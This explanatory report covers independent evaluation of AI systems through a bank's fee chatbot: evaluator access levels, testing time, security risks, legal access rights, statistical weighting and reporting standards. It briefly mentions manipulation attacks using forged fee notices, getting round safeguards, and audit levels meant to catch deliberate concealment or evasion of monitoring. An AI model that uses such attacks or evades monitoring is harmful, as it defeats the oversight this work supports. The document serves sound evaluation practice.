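Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance with the AI Act. Those who sign the part on severe risks promise independent evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code recognises three standards for what is appropriate. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept, "the state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" processes go beyond that. The Code does not list what an evaluator would get under each standard.

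AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators get the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If users can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, evaluators should be able to as well.

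Charnock and colleagues try to make the Code's standards concrete. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, and combine the three into access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, a version trained without refusals, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, full access to the filters |
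| Information | System prompt, topics left out of training, statements about internal tests, how the filters work | Tool configurations, sampling settings, how the developer ran its own tests | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

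Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. The levels overlap, however. They describe AL1 as black-box access with minimal information and too little time to design new tests, but it requires the same 20 days as AL2. It also includes information about the design and performance of the safety filters, which they class as "substantial" on their own disclosure scale.

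The same label can also mean different things in different documents. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but place system prompts and the model's raw reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. If a contract promised "AL1 access", the two sides could disagree about whether the evaluator may read the system prompt, so the bank's schedule names each item instead.

The bank's evaluator would have roughly AL1 access on Charnock and colleagues' list, plus a few items from AL2, but would still see nearly everything the bank itself can see. The levels don't cover logs of real use, which the evaluator needs to settle the claim about fees. The AEF-1 wording is easier to apply to an ordinary application because it ties access to the characteristic under test. The separation of access, information and time also applies, though a bank that rents its model has no training data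 or gradients to offer.

### How long evaluators get

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of models that pose severe risks. Developers have often given much less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less before release. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading company that gave evaluators more than 20 business days.

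With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat failed runs. They tend to rely on public benchmarks and basic attempts to break the safeguards, so they find mostly obvious faults. Longer periods take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. They can also make the result less relevant, because the developer may keep changing the model until release while the evaluators test an earlier version.

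A bank with a live chatbot has no release date to protect, so the argument for short evaluations is weaker. Twenty business days is also at the upper end of the two to four weeks common in the Singapore pilot. If the bank could offer only ten, deeper access would recover some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples, and a trace can locate the cause of a wrong fee without dozens of repeated questions. A large bundle of documents would not help, because nobody would have time to read it. Even with deeper access, people would still need the hours to read the log sample.

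### Security and staff time, rigour and independence

Developers' main argument for limiting access is the risk of leaks and misuse. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. With enough queries, an evaluator could also train a copy of a model or work out details of its design. Providing access also takes up staff time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. It recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

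Evaluators reply that a company that decides what access is necessary can also decide what they will find. With little information about internal tests, they cannot tell whether the company has published only its best results. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. They think that leaks are unlikely and that developers could offer AL2 now, using safeguards from other industries such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. The British government's roadmap for AI assurance, published in September 2025, also found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need".

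Public evidence does not settle how large the security risk is. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, that many of their examples did not involve evaluators and that companies disclose few incidents. The incidents at the AI Security Institute and Irregular are firmer evidence that outside testing can cause harm. In both, an experiment reached outside systems, and giving the evaluators less information about the model would not have prevented it.

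Hurel and colleagues, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, rate how far each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. "High" means that the access is a main route for an attack that would otherwise be much harder. Their matrix covers only closed frontier models, but four of its eight kinds of access resemble what the bank would give:

| Access | Highest rating | What it refers to at the bank |
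|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | High, for getting round safeguards | The evaluator's successful attacks would work for anyone who obtained them |
| Seeing the configuration | Medium, for four risks | The system prompt could help an attacker write a better forged notice |
| Seeing test data and results | High, for accidental exposure | The unpublished findings list the chatbot's weaknesses |
| Using tools and connected systems | High, for access that outlasts the evaluation | A forgotten login to the card system's stand-in could remain open |

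The ratings suggest that the bank should protect the evaluator's notes at least as carefully as its own system prompt. But none of the eight kinds of access covers users' conversations, which are the bank's most sensitive material. A bank that used the matrix as its only checklist would overlook the mortgage customers' conversations in its logs.

The controls that go with the matrix are easier to reuse. To stop access from outlasting the evaluation, Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, a checklist for ending the engagement, a search for dormant accounts and a contract with an end date. They make the developer responsible for every technical control and both sides responsible for every contractual one. They also say that some controls are the evaluator's responsibility alone, but they assign none that way. In the bank's case, it would be sensible to add at least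 one, requiring the evaluator to encrypt its own notes.

The people and organisations behind these documents have interests in this argument. Google supported the RUSI project, whose workshops included staff from AI companies as well as evaluators, and Cuthbert leads cybersecurity research at the bank Santander. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes what its member companies do or have considered. The AI Evaluator Forum represents organisations that want access. The ERA Fellowship, a research programme in Cambridge, supported Charnock and colleagues, who include Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper against relying on black-box access. These interests help explain why the Frontier Model Forum starts from minimum disclosure and Charnock and colleagues start from what evaluators need, but they don't make the proposals wrong.

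Evaluators have financial ties too. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. The bank's schedule should include the same promise, and the evaluator should disclose who paid.

### Access that the law compels

The bank's evaluator depends heavily on the access schedule because the law gives a private evaluator of an ordinary chatbot almost no right of access. Most legal rights of access belong to public authorities and concern high-risk systems, very large platforms or the most capable models.

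Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and data that a provider used to develop a high-risk system, as well as the conditional right to source code. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires. Providers must give an authority access to the logs if it makes a reasoned request.

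These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even for a high-risk system, which the fee chatbot probably is not, the Act requires a record of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not expressly require the full text of every conversation. An evaluator who needs the text has to ask for it specifically. The bank could reasonably choose to keep its logs for six months, since the 90-day limit in this invented example could expire before the evaluator draws a sample.

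Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce separate powers over general-purpose models, including the kind that the bank rents. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". As of April 2026, a draft of more detailed rules defined these tools to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed the draft. It argued that testing through an API cannot identify some serious risks, and that clear rules would make long court cases about the Commission's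 powers less likely. Nobody could use these powers on behalf of the bank's evaluator, though a Commission evaluation of the rented model might produce findings that the bank could read.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives private auditors stronger rights, but only at online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, those companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors' fees may not depend on the result. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study risks to society. A detailed procedure for these requests has applied since 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously weaken security or expose trade secrets.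 The platform must ask within 15 days and propose another way to meet the researchers' purpose.

The bank and the evaluator could copy that last rule into their clause on withheld access. If the bank refused to export conversations, for example, it would have to let the evaluator read them on site or provide counts from the evaluator's own queries, and the evaluator would judge whether that was enough to test the claim.

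Financial law may give the bank a right to audit the supplier. Article 30 of DORA, the law that also requires attack tests on banks' live systems, applies to contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical or important functions. These contracts must let the bank, a third party it appoints and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier. If this would affect the supplier's other clients, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance. A chatbot that only answers questions about fees may not support a critical or important function. If it can also block stolen cards, the bank has a better case, and should check whether its contract already includes the audit right before asking for access as a favour.

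## Combining partial evidence and reporting its limits

When testing ends, the bank's evaluator has results from the staging copy, the March logs and the live chatbot. The copy shows how often the chatbot fails on each kind of request, and the logs show how often customers make each kind. Together they give an estimate of the failure rate in real use, which the evaluator can compare with the estimate from reading logged conversations.

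### Weighting staging results by real use

Suppose the evaluator divides requests into routine questions, complaints and manipulation attempts, such as forged fee notices. The evaluator runs 3,000 test conversations of each type on the copy and counts those in which the chatbot misstates a fee or a rule. Reviewers label a random sample of the March conversations by type to estimate each type's share of real use. The figures are invented.

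| Type of request | Share of real use | Failures in 3,000 cases | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 90% | 15 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Complaints | 8% | 120 | 4% | 0.32% |
| Manipulation attempts | 2% | 900 | 30% | 0.60% |
| All | 100% | 1,035 of 9,000 | 11.5% | 1.37% |

Pooling all the cases gives a failure rate of 11.5%. That rate is high because a third of the test cases were manipulation attempts, which make up only 2% of real use. Multiplying the failure rate for each type of case by its share of real use and adding the products gives a weighted rate of 1.37%, or about 13,700 bad conversations a month. Manipulation attempts account for 44% of them.

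The evaluator could have avoided weighting by sending the copy 9,000 requests in their real proportions, but only about 180 would have been manipulation attempts. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach of testing more of the risky cases and correcting for it afterwards, to catch severe failures too rare to appear in a replay of ordinary traffic.

The margin of error is calculated with the same formula as for the two-stage log sample, but with three groups instead of two. The standard error is 0.12 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.13% to 1.61%. Routine questions contribute 92% of the variance because they make up most real use. Splitting the same 9,000 cases into 6,500 routine questions, 1,600 complaints and 900 manipulation attempts would narrow the interval to between 1.19% and 1.55%.

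These intervals treat the shares of real use as exact. If reviewers had labelled only 1,000 conversations to estimate them, the first interval would widen to between 1.02% and 1.72%. With 10,000 labelled conversations, it would hardly change.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases the evaluator picked. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval is 74% to 89%, the range to expect from other sets of similar questions. But questions that look similar can give very different results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewording harmful queries without changing their meaning shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

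Thirty forged notices tried 100 times each would count as closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, as with test questions that share a line of the fee table. NIST, the US government's standards institute, shows in its report AI 800-3 how a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each question and so measure the uncertainty more accurately.

Weighting also lets the evaluator estimate the failure rate if customers' behaviour changed, which the log estimate does not show. If somebody posted a working forged notice online and manipulation attempts doubled to 4% of use, with routine questions falling by the same amount, the failure rate would rise to 1.96%.

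### When the copy and the logs disagree

Reviewers read a sample of logged conversations, some flagged by a classifier and some not, which gave a failure rate of 1.0%, with an interval of 0.85% to 1.14%. This interval slightly overlaps the other method's interval, but that doesn't mean the estimates agree. They differ by 0.37 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.12² + 0.076²), or 0.14. If both methods were measuring the same rate, a gap of at least 2.6 standard errors would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

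The bank's claim of fewer than one bad conversation in 1,000 is false on either estimate, so the evaluator can report this without explaining the gap between them. The gap would matter if the bank had promised a rate below 1.2%, because the logs would support that promise and the copy's results would cast doubt on it. It also matters for deciding what to fix, since the copy's results suggest that manipulation is the largest source of failures.

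There are three likely explanations, and the evaluator can work out how large each would have to be to account for the whole gap.

The evaluator built the manipulation cases from attacks that had already worked on the copy, so customers' attempts may succeed less often. If they succeeded about 11% of the time instead of 30%, the weighted rate would match the logs. OpenAI's results suggest that difficult test prompts are a poor guide to real use. Williams and colleagues looked at failures whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. For these failures, prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replays of ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

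An outdated fee table on the copy would mostly cause errors in routine questions. It would explain the whole gap only if 12 or 13 of the 15 routine failures involved changed charges. The evaluator can check all 15 in about half an hour.

The logs would match the copy if reviewers had missed about 19 failures among the 4,990 unflagged conversations they passed. To check this, a fee specialist could reread 1,000 of these conversations, chosen at random. If there were 19 missed failures, the chance that the sample contained none would be about 1.4%.

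Replaying logged requests on the copy separates these explanations, because the requests stay the same while the system changes. The evaluator takes 300 manipulation attempts from the logs and sends them to the copy, which runs the version the live chatbot used in March. Two new reviewers then grade the original answers and the copy's answers without knowing which are which.

| Original answers that fail | Copy's answers that fail | Likely explanation |
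|---|---|---|
| About 33 of 300 | About 33 of 300 | The evaluator's attacks were harsher than customers' |
| About 33 of 300 | About 90 of 300 | The copy is easier to fool than the live chatbot, perhaps because it lacks a filter |
| About 90 of 300 | About 90 of 300 | The first reviewers missed failures in the logs |

Williams and colleagues used the same logic to separate two sources of forecasting error. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 in the test environment and compared the results with the production rate, so any difference had to come from the environment. They then compared those replays with GPT-5.4's replies to older conversations, which had come from GPT-5.2, so any difference had to come from the change in requests. The two errors sometimes partly cancelled each other out. So even if the bank's two estimates had agreed, that could have been a coincidence,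 with harsh attacks raising the copy's figure and tidy stand-in tools lowering it.

Graders also need to use the same definition of failure for both sources. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 9,000 answers each. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. The ratio between their failure rates depended on which of these behaviors counted as failures. Reviewers of the bank's logs and graders of the copy could disagree about whether an answer that gives the right fee but omits an exception is a failure.

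The evaluator should report the two estimates separately rather than average them, because an average would describe neither the live chatbot nor the copy. The log estimate remains the better evidence on the bank's claim, and the report should give the weighted estimate beside it, with whatever the replay showed about the gap.

### Stating what the evaluator could see

Readers need to know what access the evaluator had, but many reports omit it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports that developers and outside organisations published on leading AI models between 2023 and 2025. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and none described them comprehensively. The reports averaged 0.35 out of 2 for access, compared with 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered.

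Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report list what the auditors excluded and why, including any access that the company denied. The bank's evaluator could put the following invented statement near the front of the report:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instances tested | 9,000 cases on the staging copy, 5,500 logged conversations from March, and 516 messages from ten volunteers on the live service |
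| Version | One dated model release, prompt version 41 and both filters on, in the logs as well as the tests |
| Who drew the sample | The evaluator, at random from the bank's list of all March conversations |
| Refused | The model supplier declined to provide daily counts of the bank's calls |
| Not checked | Whether the March log was complete, and how the copy handles the second language |
| Claims left unsupported | That no other forged notice would work, and that the copy's results hold in the second language |

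The last row matters most to readers who want to rely on the evaluation, because it shows how the gaps in access limit the conclusions. Without it, they have to work out for themselves what a missing call count implies.

A weak version of the main finding might be:

> Independent testing shows that the chatbot gives correct answers 98.6% of the time.

This comes from the weighted rate, but it hides where the tests ran and claims accuracy on everything when the evaluator checked only fees and rules. It also makes a failed claim sound like a pass. A sounder version would be:

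> In March, about 1.0% of customers' conversations with the chatbot contained a misstated fee or rule (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 1.14%). The bank had claimed fewer than 0.1%. The estimate comes from 5,500 conversations that the evaluator chose from the bank's log. The evaluator could not confirm that the log was complete.

### Three guides to reporting

Published guidance covers parts of such a statement, mostly for tests of models rather than deployed applications. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report following STREAM gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the uncertainty of the results and the findings that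 would prove its conclusions wrong. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer shows them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. STREAM measures how well a report describes an evaluation, so a poor but well-documented test could score highly.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports on their leading models in spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what would disprove the conclusions. These reports were among the most detailed available, and they predated STREAM.

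One case from the comparison shows that the choice of test version can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for its o3 and o1 models on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The bank's evaluator could borrow STREAM's questions about versions, safeguards and uncertainty, but the checklist doesn't cover whether a test copy matched the live system or who drew a sample of real use.

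The second guide, *Best Practice* (July 2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It is the network's first guidance document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators record the model version, the company serving it, any known serving details and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that they keep full logs, report uncertainty and disclose any sign that the model mentioned being tested.

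The network advises evaluators who adjust their prompts to get better results to do so on one set of test items and report results from another. This advice is especially useful for the bank's forged notices. If the bank's evaluator improved some notices until they worked and then counted them in the results, the 30% figure would overstate the failure rate even for that kind of attack. However, the document covers automated tests of models and leaves out attack testing, the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, which make up most of the bank's evaluation.

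Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how confident the auditors are. The levels apply to audits of companies that build the most capable models, and are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and a few internal documents | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
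| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some model internals, logs and staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in parts they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full internals and continuous monitoring | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
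| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The bank's evaluation is much smaller, and no single level describes it. It covers one system in 20 business days, as an AAL-1 audit might, but it also checks that the tested system matches the deployed one, which Brundage and colleagues expect only from AAL-2 upwards. Readers who saw only the label "AAL-1" would not learn about this stronger evidence or the missing call counts.

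The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) lists shared reporting standards for tests of whole systems among the things the field still needs.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

The international auditing standard ISA 705 sets out three kinds of modified opinion for accounts that auditors cannot fully endorse. Auditors give a qualified opinion when they endorse the accounts except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion when they conclude that the accounts are wrong as a whole. In a disclaimer of opinion, they decline to give a verdict.

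The auditor's choice between these opinions depends on whether the accounts are wrong or evidence is missing, and on whether the effects are "pervasive". Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a US standard, limits on an audit's scope can require a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, whether the client or circumstances imposed them, and the auditor's report must give the reasons.

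The bank's evaluator could use the same distinctions. Refusing to give a failure rate without the March logs would be a disclaimer of opinion, but the evaluator could still report the attacks that worked on the copy. If the logs had shown no failures but nobody could confirm that they were complete, the evaluator could support the claim only for the logged conversations.

With the actual results, the evaluator can report that the claim is false. The log holds about 9,960 bad conversations in a million. The rate could be as low as 0.1% only if the log omitted nearly nine million conversations, all of them free of errors. The missing call counts could not make the claim true, so the evaluator does not need to qualify the finding because of them.

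Brundage and colleagues go further, citing ISA 705 and AS 3105 to argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. But a qualified opinion or a disclaimer for missing evidence is not a finding that the hidden records are bad. An evaluator needs some other reason to conclude that, such as several refusals that all concern the same failure. For a single unexplained refusal, it is safer to write that the bank has not established its claim.

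The comparison with financial auditing has limits, because auditors judge accounts against shared rules and many readers of company reports already recognise their standard phrases. If a chatbot evaluator wrote only "qualified opinion", most readers would not know what it meant, so the report has to explain the exception.

### Whether caveats make a report useless

A board member who reads six caveats before the first result may reasonably conclude that the evaluation found nothing. NIST's draft guidance on testing language models, AI 800-2, advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty and avoid generalising results beyond their intended scope, according to ExecutiveGov. Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* objects that people without technical training increasingly rely on such results for important decisions and may not understand confidence intervals or caveats about particular benchmarks.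 It recommends translating the statistics into summaries of risk.

The objection is a good argument against long lists of caveats, but not against stating limits. To decide where each caveat goes, the evaluator can assume the worst case and check whether the main finding would change. The missing call counts would not change the verdict on the bank's claim, so one sentence about them is enough. If missing conversations could overturn a favourable verdict, the evaluator should say so in the first paragraph. Caveats about the copy's second language can go in the scope table.

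Different readers also need different amounts of detail. The Canadian institute distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's owner, who may need the full list of weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board and executives get the whole report, while outsiders get a summary and the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. The bank's public summary could leave out the wording of the forged notices but should keep the failure rate, the version tested and the refused request.

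The summary for every audience can begin by stating that in March, about one conversation in 100 contained a wrong fee or rule, ten times the limit the bank had claimed. Before publishing, the evaluator can give the summary to a few people at the bank who know nothing about the tests and ask them what the evaluation found and what it could not check. If they get either answer wrong, the evaluator should rewrite the summary.
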